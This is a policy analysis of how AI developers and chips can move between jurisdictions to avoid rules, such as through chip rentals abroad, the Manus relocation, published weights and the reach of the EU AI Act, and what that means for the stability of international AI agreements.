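# Jurisdictional arbitrage and the stability of international AI agreements

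## What is jurisdictional arbitrage, and what makes an AI agreement stable?

The United States bars Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its Blackwell processors to companies in China. In 2025 INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 of them by renting them from a telecommunications company in Jakarta. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports both the deal and lawyers' view that it was legal.

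Jurisdictional arbitrage means placing an activity, an asset or a legal entity under whichever country's rules suit it best, usually to avoid stricter ones. It is a problem for any international agreement on AI because the agreement binds only the states that join it, and most of what it would restrict can move between countries. This includes chips, the computing runs that train a model, the trained model's parameters (its weights), researchers and company headquarters. Remote access means using chips in another place over a network without owning or receiving them, so very little has to move. INF Tech, for example, used servers in Jakarta from Shanghai.

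National rules on AI already differ a good deal. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management by AI developers is still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. An agreement with hard limits on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, would make the rules inside and outside it differ much more. A stricter agreement would give developers more to gain by moving outside it.

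### Moving, staying out, leaving and cheating

Jurisdictional arbitrage is an old practice. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. The modern legal literature developed around finance and tax. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, uses "regulatory arbitrage" for any structuring of activity to exploit gaps or differences in the law, and follows the legal scholar Annelise Riles in separating jurisdictional from categorical arbitrage. Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences between two countries' laws. Categorical arbitrage exploits differences between two legal labels for much the same activity, as when Uber structures its business so that its drivers do not count as employees. An AI developer could do either, by training a model abroad or by training at home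 and splitting the work into runs that each fall under a legal threshold. Better drafting can deal with run-splitting, but not with a data centre in another country.

Firms with few physical assets can move quickly. Before the European Union's privacy regulation took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. When Ireland cracked down on a tax structure that Apple had used, Apple moved the arrangement to Jersey. Pollman asks why companies do not do this far more often. Part of her answer is that a country's lenient rule comes bundled with the rest of its laws, its investors and its workforce, and a firm that wants the rule may not want the rest. Cloud computing makes it easier to separate them. INF Tech, for example, could use chips in Indonesia without hiring or raising money there.

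Arbitrage, unlike smuggling, is lawful, or at least arguably so. In one alleged smuggling case, US prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of running a $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, and he has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). The line between arbitrage and smuggling can also shift after the fact. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences where data centres abroad provide large amounts of such computing power to Chinese companies, and the responsible agency now maintains that its regulations had prohibited these rentals since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with some mockery.

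A firm can move its activity to another country while every state involved keeps its word. This is different from three things that states do. A state may never join an agreement, in which case it owes the members nothing and breaks no promise by hosting what they forbid. A state may join and later withdraw, usually after a notice period in which its obligations still hold and the others can prepare. Or a state may remain a party and cheat in secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has seen all three: India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, North Korea withdrew and built weapons, and Iran, in the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has pursued a weapon as a signatory, a charge Iran has long denied. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

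The distinction matters because these acts require largely different remedies. Inspectors can catch a party that cheats, but they have no authority in a country that never signed. A long notice period helps against withdrawal, but not against a company that changes its cloud provider over a weekend. Some schemes combine these acts. For example, MIRI warns that a party could secretly place research in the unmonitored territory of a non-party, which would put the party in breach but not its host.

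### Which state can give the order

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies. It normally does not bind companies directly. Each party has to regulate its own firms through its own law, so the agreement can cover only firms under the legal authority of at least one party, and its effect depends on how well each party enforces it.

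States usually claim that authority on one of three grounds: territory, nationality or effects. Territory covers what happens on a state's soil, nationality covers its citizens and companies wherever they act, and effects covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, especially on the state's market. Laws based on nationality or effects are often extraterritorial, meaning they apply to conduct outside the state's borders.

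A single data centre can fall under several jurisdictions. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) describes one on the Indonesian island of Batam that belongs to the American company Oracle. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, estimates that it has as much computing power as 84,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Indonesia has authority over the site and the United States over its owner. If the site served customers in Europe, the European Union could claim authority over the service.

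American export controls also base jurisdiction on the origin of the goods. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule applies to covered chips anywhere in the world, even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product. The rule requires a licence when a data centre provides computing power above a set threshold to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Washington is therefore regulating a Chinese company's use of an Indonesian data centre, and it claims the authority to do so because of the origin of the chips.

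Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a game in which a government sets rules, companies comply or evade them, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad, for instance on the ground that foreign conduct has effects at home. A company that finds the result too burdensome can leave the market. The effects ground therefore gives a state little power over developers who can do without its customers. Lancieri and colleagues also argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of EU law. If they are right, arbitrage can also happen inside an agreement, because a firm can base itself in whichever member state enforces the common rules most weakly.

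Long-arm rules can also fragment the common market, because each country makes separate demands. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies have to balance this risk against the risk of arbitrage. He expects this to push countries with similar interests towards harmonising their rules in clubs. In the context of treaties, a club is a group that gives benefits only to its members or penalises outsiders.

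### Why members stay or leave

The states that accept an agreement's obligations form a coalition, and firms can form one too. Members give up something by restraining themselves, perhaps revenue or a military advantage. Much of the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everyone, including those who did not restrain themselves. Free-riding is enjoying that benefit without sharing the burden. An actor's outside option is what it can expect to get if it stays out of the agreement or leaves it.

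An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, given how the others would respond. It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Neither property makes an agreement good. An agreement that requires nothing of its members is internally stable, and one among a few careful states is externally stable if all the outsiders prefer to free-ride.

Whether a state benefits from leaving depends heavily on how the others respond. If a small state leaves and the rest carry on, it keeps most of the safety benefit without the burden of complying. If one of the leading AI powers leaves, the rest may well give up on the agreement too, so it has to weigh membership against an open race. That prospect can deter a large member from leaving, but it also makes the agreement fragile, because one suspected defection could be enough to end it. MIRI warns that states that discover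 another state rushing to build superintelligence, and doubt they can stop it, may abandon their own compliance and join the race.

Leakage occurs when restricted activity moves to places without the restriction instead of ending. It turns arbitrage by firms into a problem for the coalition of states. Suppose that members cap the size of training runs and some developers shift their runs to a non-party. The members get less safety for the same sacrifice. The host gains investment and expertise, which give it stronger reasons to stay out. The firms that stayed behind face cheaper competitors, and MIRI expects firms in that position to lobby their governments against joining. Leakage can therefore destabilize the coalition even if no state breaks a promise.

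The costs of membership also fall unevenly. MIRI points out that monitoring outsiders is most expensive early on, when there are many to watch and few members to share the work, and that the burden is greatest for small countries with little intelligence capacity of their own. It may be sensible for these countries to wait before joining, even if they want the agreement to succeed.

### Who holds the chips, the machines and the models

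How much a departure matters depends on what the departing state or firm controls. A handful of companies control much of AI, though the available figures measure different things. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives shares of all contract chipmaking, including phone chips, so it is only a rough guide to AI processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the world's AI computing power, or compute, at the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled chips and does not count compute that Chinese companies rent abroad as theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that leading developers use, whoever owns it. For lithography, memory and chip design, the table follows MIRI's account, which names the dominant firms.

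| Layer | Who holds it | Few firms or few states? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines (MIRI) | One firm, in the Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes almost all AI processors (MIRI); in the second quarter of 2026 it took 72.5% of foundry revenue, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (TrendForce) | One firm, from Taiwan |
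| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate (MIRI) | Three firms, in South Korea and the United States |
| Chip design | US companies, mostly Nvidia (MIRI); Google's own chips supply roughly a fifth of world AI compute (arithmetic from Epoch AI) | A few firms, nearly all in one state |
| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of AI compute, Google alone about 25%; Chinese companies own just over 5% (Epoch AI) | Five firms with one home state, and sites in many |
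| Frontier models | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI are among the top developers (Epoch AI) | A few US-owned firms, with Chinese developers close behind |

When one firm is the only supplier in a layer of the chip supply chain, its home government can cut off supply with a single licensing decision, and a fabrication plant or lithography factory cannot move to a laxer country at short notice. But a coalition would struggle to control that layer if that government did not join. For example, a coalition that lacked the Netherlands would have no direct authority over ASML. In memory, South Korea and the United States each have a supplier, so if only one of them restricted sales, buyers could turn to the other country's supplier.

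Most of the leading firms in chip design, data centres and frontier models are American. The US government can therefore regulate them wherever they build, and no other state could make up for its absence from an agreement. Data centre ownership has also become more concentrated. According to a separate count by Epoch AI, the five largest owners' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. But a government that oversees so few large firms also hears from them often, and their interests affect whether it joins an agreement.

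When a few firms dominate a market, a public rule can spread through their private contracts. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, a week after the November rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips had reportedly told cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese renters. This is stricter than Nvidia's own limit of half. The report comes from two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. China has threatened countermeasures.

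The leading developers could try to restrain themselves by agreement, without a treaty. Five companies can negotiate more easily than a hundred states, but Epoch AI estimates that these five together hold probably under half of the world's AI computing power. Its median estimates for December 2025, which have wide error margins, range from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. A competitor that hadn't signed the agreement could use the computing power held outside the five. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a rule that binds the owners of data centres would reach both developers and many of their potential rivals.

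Concentration gives the least control at the model layer. China has a small share of the hardware, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* puts Chinese open-weight models only months behind the leading American ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it in any country. Hardware is harder to copy, and MIRI argues that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips. MIRI is an advocate, but the figures for fabrication and ownership fit its argument. The argument depends on China joining, however, because China has the world's third-largest foundry, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications.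 Such a coalition would most need the United States and China, which also have the best prospects outside it.

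## How can AI development move out of reach of a country's rules?

Every rule on AI applies to a specific thing, such as a data centre, a company or a sale, so a developer can escape the rule by moving only that thing. Five routes matter most, and developers often combine them. The times and costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | What the rule usually attaches to | What moves | Time and cost |
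|---|---|---|---|
| Training in another country | The place of the training run, or the hardware | Code, data and the computing job | Days or weeks with rented chips; years and billions of dollars to build a large site |
| Moving the headquarters or the ownership | The company's legal seat, or its owners | The legal entity, often with its core staff | Months; legal fees, lay-offs and perhaps the home market |
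| Publishing the weights | The developer or cloud company that controls access | A copy of the trained parameters | Hours and very little money, but the developer gives up exclusive control |
| Moving researchers | A person's location, employer or nationality | Skill and knowledge of unpublished methods | Weeks or months; salaries and visas |
| Serving users from abroad | The provider's presence in the country, or its sales there | Only the service, over a network | Immediate; the provider risks losing the market |

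### Training in another country

Copyright law shows how a rule tied to the place of training can fail, because it generally governs only copying within a state's own territory. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, although people there could use the model.

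A state can respond by regulating what goes into a training run. The American rule on chip rentals, for example, still applies when the chips are abroad. A state can also require cloud companies to check their customers, much as banks do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews such proposals and notes that training customers are relatively easy to check because they tend to be large, identifiable and committed to long-running jobs. But a cloud company in a country outside the agreement has no duty to check its customers, unless another state can impose one through the company's owner or suppliers.

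A state can also regulate the finished model when it enters the market. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, applying the same rules to providers inside and outside the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and argues that developers can still arbitrage the Act. It questions, among other things, how far European copyright law applies to training outside the EU.

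A developer may not even need to move the training run abroad. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), but it sets no such threshold for the computing a model does when it answers questions. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that does more computing when it answers. The developer could train the second model at home, well below the threshold, and run it on chips abroad. Ansari's numbers are illustrative, but Bengio and colleagues report that extra computing when a model answers brings particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

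### Moving the company: the Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as web research without step-by-step instructions. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

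Both American and Chinese rules gave companies reasons to make such a move. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and China tries to keep its AI founders from taking their businesses offshore. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, reports that founders and investors hoped to avoid both sets of restrictions through "Singapore-washing". It worked on the American side, where the relocated company raised venture capital and gained access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*, a Turkish newspaper report. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* puts the American funding round before the move. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus.

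Meta promised to end Manus's remaining Chinese ownership and its operations in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry answered in January 2026 that technology exports, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions had to comply with Chinese law. In March the authorities restricted two Manus co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it, without giving reasons.

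The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. *Chinese foreign ministry says decisions regarding foreign investment made* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also describes a decision to prohibit foreign investment in the acquisition. Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, so the deal counted as foreign investment in China only if Beijing still considered Manus a Chinese asset.

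Meta maintained that the deal complied fully with the law, but it undid the purchase. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that early investors, including Tencent, were planning a $2 billion buyback that month, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. The founders and investors later bought the company back. In October Manus's parent announced more than $500 million in new funding. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, according to *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (Exame, 2026).

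Singapore did not resist when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. Chee Hong Tat, a Singaporean minister, said in July that China had broken no local law and that the home country's government decides whether a technology company may relocate to Singapore (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). If other host countries took the same view, a party to an AI agreement could stop its developers from relocating, even to countries that had not signed it.

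Other hosts may not, though, and Beijing had unusual leverage here. Two founders were within its reach, and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies, so defying Beijing would probably have cost Meta revenue. It would have been harder to stop a company whose founders had all emigrated and whose buyer did no business in China. China was also trying to keep a valuable company, and a government might try less hard to keep a developer it saw mainly as a safety problem.

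### Headquarters, ownership and origin

A jurisdiction test based on a company's headquarters is simple to apply, because every company has to register an address somewhere. It is also the easiest test for a company to avoid by restructuring.

Anthropic already refused to offer its models in China and certain other places. In September 2025, it also began refusing companies controlled by owners from those places, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group would therefore be refused, even though its own headquarters are outside China. The American rule on chip rentals is likewise based on a company's ultimate parent as well as its headquarters.

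Ownership is harder to check, since shares can pass through several holding companies. A threshold of one half also misses a company whose several Chinese shareholders together own less than half. Anthropic's wider reference to control may cover some of these companies, but control is harder to prove than a shareholding. A company can also change owners in a single transaction, such as Meta's proposed purchase of Manus. Anthropic's policy binds only its own customers, so a company it turns away can go to a competitor with looser terms.

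Beijing seems to have relied on origin instead. A company can change its address and shareholders but not where it started, so an origin test is hard to evade. However, a state can use it only against companies that grew up on its territory.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights stays where it was, and its government can still punish it, but nobody can recall the copies. Beijing could order Meta to give Manus back, and a state can close a data centre that breaks its rules, but no comparable order works on a file that thousands of people in many countries have already downloaded.

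Publishing a model also removes the cloud company as a checkpoint. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor or control a model in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and others can remove the safeguards inside the model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five.

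DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a RAND study that found Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months, with the largest gains in developing countries. ITIF uses the figure to argue against foreign regulation of American companies. The figure shows how quickly people can adopt a new model, but not that they chose it to escape a rule.

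Restrictions on closed models may increase demand for open ones. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the US Commerce Department's ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 model damaged trust among users abroad, even though the department reversed it. The American defence contractor Palantir even advised its customers around the world to use open-weight models.

A state that wants to stop published model weights from putting AI beyond the reach of its rules has to act before publication, for instance by requiring a licence to release weights above some level of capability. After publication, it can only try to control the hardware that people need to run the model. But a published model does not improve by itself. If an agreement stopped the training of more capable models, outsiders could do at least what the models already in circulation allow, but they would still need chips to go further.

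### Moving researchers

The restrictions on Manus's co-founders are the clearest documented case of a state using control over people to hold on to AI development. China has since widened its powers. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 give the authorities a broad legal framework for influencing cross-border flows of capital and personnel, according to CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026). *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) presents the rules as a follow-up to the Manus ban.

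Democracies rarely stop their citizens from leaving, so they are more likely to regulate what those citizens do abroad. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for American citizens and residents who support advanced chip production in China. A coalition could write a similar rule for work on frontier models. The rule would not cover foreign researchers who trained in a member country and then went home, and enforcing it would require knowing what people do at work abroad.

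How much knowledge people take with them when they leave depends on who goes. One researcher can take an idea to a new employer but not the computing power to test it, while a whole team can rebuild much of how a laboratory works. Manus had already moved its core team to Singapore when China restricted the two founders. The restriction gave Beijing leverage over the deal but came too late to keep most of the team's knowledge in the country.

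### Serving users from abroad

A provider that already operates abroad doesn't have to move anything. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot how they handled Italians' personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

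The app stores matter because Apple and Google have European businesses to protect. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that authorities have little leverage over sites hosted abroad. The EU's AI Act tries to address this by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union whom regulators can hold responsible. A provider with no assets or paying customers in Europe might not appoint one. The state can then order internet companies to block the service, but determined users can usually get around the block.

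### The game between states and firms

In each route, a firm moves and the state decides whether to follow. This choice is central to the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, which runs from a government's first rule to a firm's possible withdrawal from the market. A government may not regulate at first because it sees little harm, enforcement costs too much, or firms have captured the regulator, so it serves their interests instead of the public's. If the government does regulate, firms are more likely to comply when evasion costs more or when they fear the government will escalate.

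Whether firms evade a rule depends largely on how the government responds to evasion. Suppose complying costs a firm c, moving costs it m, and the firm thinks the state will extend its rule to the new location with probability p. If the firm would comply after an extension, moving costs it m + pc on average, while staying costs it c. It gains by moving only if m < (1 − p)c. If complying costs $100 million and moving costs $40 million, the firm should move only if it thinks an extension is less than 60% likely.

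A state can deter later moves by visibly pursuing an early one. One person briefed on Beijing's thinking told the Financial Times that the Manus order was meant mostly to stop similar deals, because a completed deal is hard to unwind. The Manus deal was unwound within months, which presumably made the warning more convincing. But the threat can make a firm lose no more than its access to the state's market, so if complying would cost the firm more than that market is worth, it will leave when the state extends its rule.

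In Lancieri and colleagues' game-theoretic model, the firm moves last because it can always withdraw from a market. Manus could not withdraw, because China had power over both its founders and its buyer. The model therefore fits a state regulating foreign sellers better than it fits a state that has some of the firm's key people under its control.

Their second stage involves many states and firms. States compete for AI entrepreneurs and investment, so a state with light regulation can gain some of what a stricter one loses. Firms play governments off against each other and try to capture regulators. Lancieri and colleagues cite the French developer Mistral as a partial example in the EU, and American technology companies as another. They also suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of his predecessor's safety measures, may have served as an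 invitation to move to the United States.

They describe four possible outcomes: national regimes coexist and tolerate some evasion, states harmonise their rules, one large jurisdiction's rules become the standard everywhere, or the world splits into separate national systems. They expect a partial split, with states insisting on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data while cooperating where it benefits them. They worry most about harmonisation on the firms' terms, with weak rules everywhere. They support the model with historical examples but do not estimate how often each outcome occurs, so the model is more useful for tracing incentives than for prediction.

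Firms are in a stronger position in this second stage when a country has only a few frontier developers. Losing one would seriously harm the country, so a firm can use the possibility of leaving in negotiations even if it has no real plan to go.

### Do AI firms actually relocate because of regulation?

There is little direct evidence that AI developers relocate to avoid safety rules. Manus, the best-documented relocation, got around rules on investment and access to technology, not safety. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that developers will seek out the EU member states with the most lenient sandboxes, which are schemes for testing products under a regulator's supervision. The prediction is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that developers have done this.

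Tobey, who leads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. One example is OpenEvidence, an American company with an AI tool for doctors, which cited regulatory risk when it left the EU and the United Kingdom. It gave up customers there but did not move its development, so the case counts as market withdrawal. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, disagrees about Europe's position, pointing out that Europe's decline in research and development began decades ago. AI rules from the 2020s can't have caused most of it.

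In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on frontier model safety, arguing that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. The governor vetoed that bill but signed a lighter one in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a hard cap on training, because the 2025 law requires far less than the vetoed bill and moving their headquarters would not necessarily have exempted them from it.

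Firms move more readily when they have little to leave behind. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studies sales of digital tokens after American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017. Issuers could sell tokens worldwide from almost anywhere, so moving to Europe was potentially cheap. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, needs a very large supply of electricity, investors who will fund years of losses, experienced researchers and paying customers. Few places outside the United States and China offer all of these, and a country with lax rules would have to supply whatever it lacked to attract a leading developer.

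Those ties constrain some developers much more than others. A start-up may need only a few dozen people, and it can rent chips in one country, register in another and build on published model weights. The largest developers are easier to find and harder to relocate, but they can avoid limits more effectively by lobbying at home than by leaving.

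## Can a large market bind developers based elsewhere?

A developer that sells to customers in the European Union has to meet the EU's conditions wherever its offices and chips are, so it can't avoid them by moving a training run to another country. Many companies find it cheaper to meet those conditions everywhere than to run a separate business for Europe, so EU rules also shape products in countries that never adopted them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that only the EU could exert such influence on its own across many areas of law, including competition, privacy, health and the environment.

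EU rules can spread when companies choose to apply them elsewhere or when foreign governments copy them into their own law. The corporate route matters more here because it does not need the consent of the developer's home government. If the United States refused to join an AI agreement, the EU could still set conditions for American developers that sell in its market.

### Do frontier models meet Bradford's conditions?

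Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, the political will to make strict ones, targets that cannot move away, and products or conduct that a firm cannot cheaply divide between markets.

The EU has about 450 million people, and a developer that depends on subscriptions and business customers would lose revenue if it couldn't sell to them. But control over market access gives the EU no leverage over a military laboratory or a company that keeps its best model for its own research.

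The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an AI Office to supervise developers and a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it, but the Commission relies heavily on what developers tell it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, admitted in November 2026 that the Commission had no overall view of recent safety incidents and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories say that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results.

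The EU has passed strict rules, but none of them caps the size of a training run or the capability of a model, so its willingness to impose such a cap is untested. A cap would also face American opposition. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

Bradford's fourth condition distinguishes consumers, who stay where they are, from capital, which can leave. In frontier AI, training runs move about as easily as capital, while the hospitals, banks and individuals that use the models do not move. A rule that applies at the point of sale is therefore more likely to hold than one that applies to the data centre.

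Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. A developer trains one model at great expense and sells it worldwide, so it cannot easily confine to Europe a rule about training data or the security of the weights. Rules about features are easier to confine, because software can detect where a user is and switch a feature off. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about how developers build models than for rules about what the product offers. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* warns that if the effect weakens in technology, it will be because lawmakers relied on it too confidently and neglected the quality of their rules.

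### How the AI Act reaches foreign providers

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The article also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the system's output is used in the EU. A firm in Singapore that used AI to rank job applicants for a French employer would fall under the Act even if all its servers were in Singapore.

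Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Publishing the weights under an open licence can relieve a provider of some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

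The Act mostly does not regulate what developers do before a model goes on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development at that stage, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer could train a dangerous model in the United States, use it only inside the company and perhaps never come under the Act. An agreement meant to limit the most capable models would have to cover that case.

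Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that any provider selling a general-purpose model in the EU should comply with the Act's copyright duty, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower standards elsewhere. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty by itself. The binding text, Article 53, requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A developer can argue that EU copyright law does not govern copying in Virginia, so such a policy requires nothing there. The Commission can answer that the duty is a condition of selling in Europe, regardless of where the copying took place.

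### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty's case against Stability AI in the English High Court shows what can happen without such a condition. Stability is based in London, where the case was heard, and some of its staff worked in Britain, so Getty had reason to suspect that some of the copying had happened there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty could not prove it because the training process was complicated, Stability had kept limited records, and its witnesses testified fairly convincingly that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the country. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial.

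Getty fell back on a British rule that a company can infringe copyright by importing or distributing an article if making it in Britain would have been an infringement. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on 4 November 2025 that an article can be purely electronic, which helped Getty, but that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. The weights never contained one, and Wiggin (2025), a law firm's account of the judgment, quotes her description of them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

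The import rule did reach abroad, but lawmakers had written it for copies, and a model is not a copy. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, commented that a developer can therefore avoid British copyright by doing the copying elsewhere, provided that the model itself does not store the works. Getty had more success with its trade mark claim. Early versions of Stability's model had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks, and the judge held Stability responsible, though she called her findings extremely limited in scope. This claim depended on what the model produced for users in Britain, so the location of the training servers did not defeat it.

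The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question on 16 December 2025. In her reasons, published as the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the point novel and important and accepted that reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, copyright owners could bring claims in Britain over models trained abroad on unlicensed copies. The appeal cannot revive the training claim, which the High Court dismissed because Getty had abandoned it.

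The Delhi High Court has taken a broader view of its own reach. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI there over the use of its reports to train ChatGPT, and OpenAI objected that its servers were outside India, citing the Getty case. The court rejected that objection on 24 July 2026. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), it reasoned that OpenAI had accessed the reports from India and served the answers to Indian users, so storage in the United States was only the last step. The court feared that developers could otherwise escape Indian law just by moving storage abroad.

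ANI still did not get an interim order, because the court provisionally treated the training as fair dealing, a permitted use. OpenAI has nevertheless appealed against the finding on territory, and evidently thinks the law's territorial reach will matter in later cases. Business Today's *OpenAI says Indian copyright law cannot govern overseas AI training* gives the hearing date as 5 December 2026.

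### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

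The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. Providers risk a fine if they give incorrect or misleading answers, though receiving a request does not mean they are accused of a breach.

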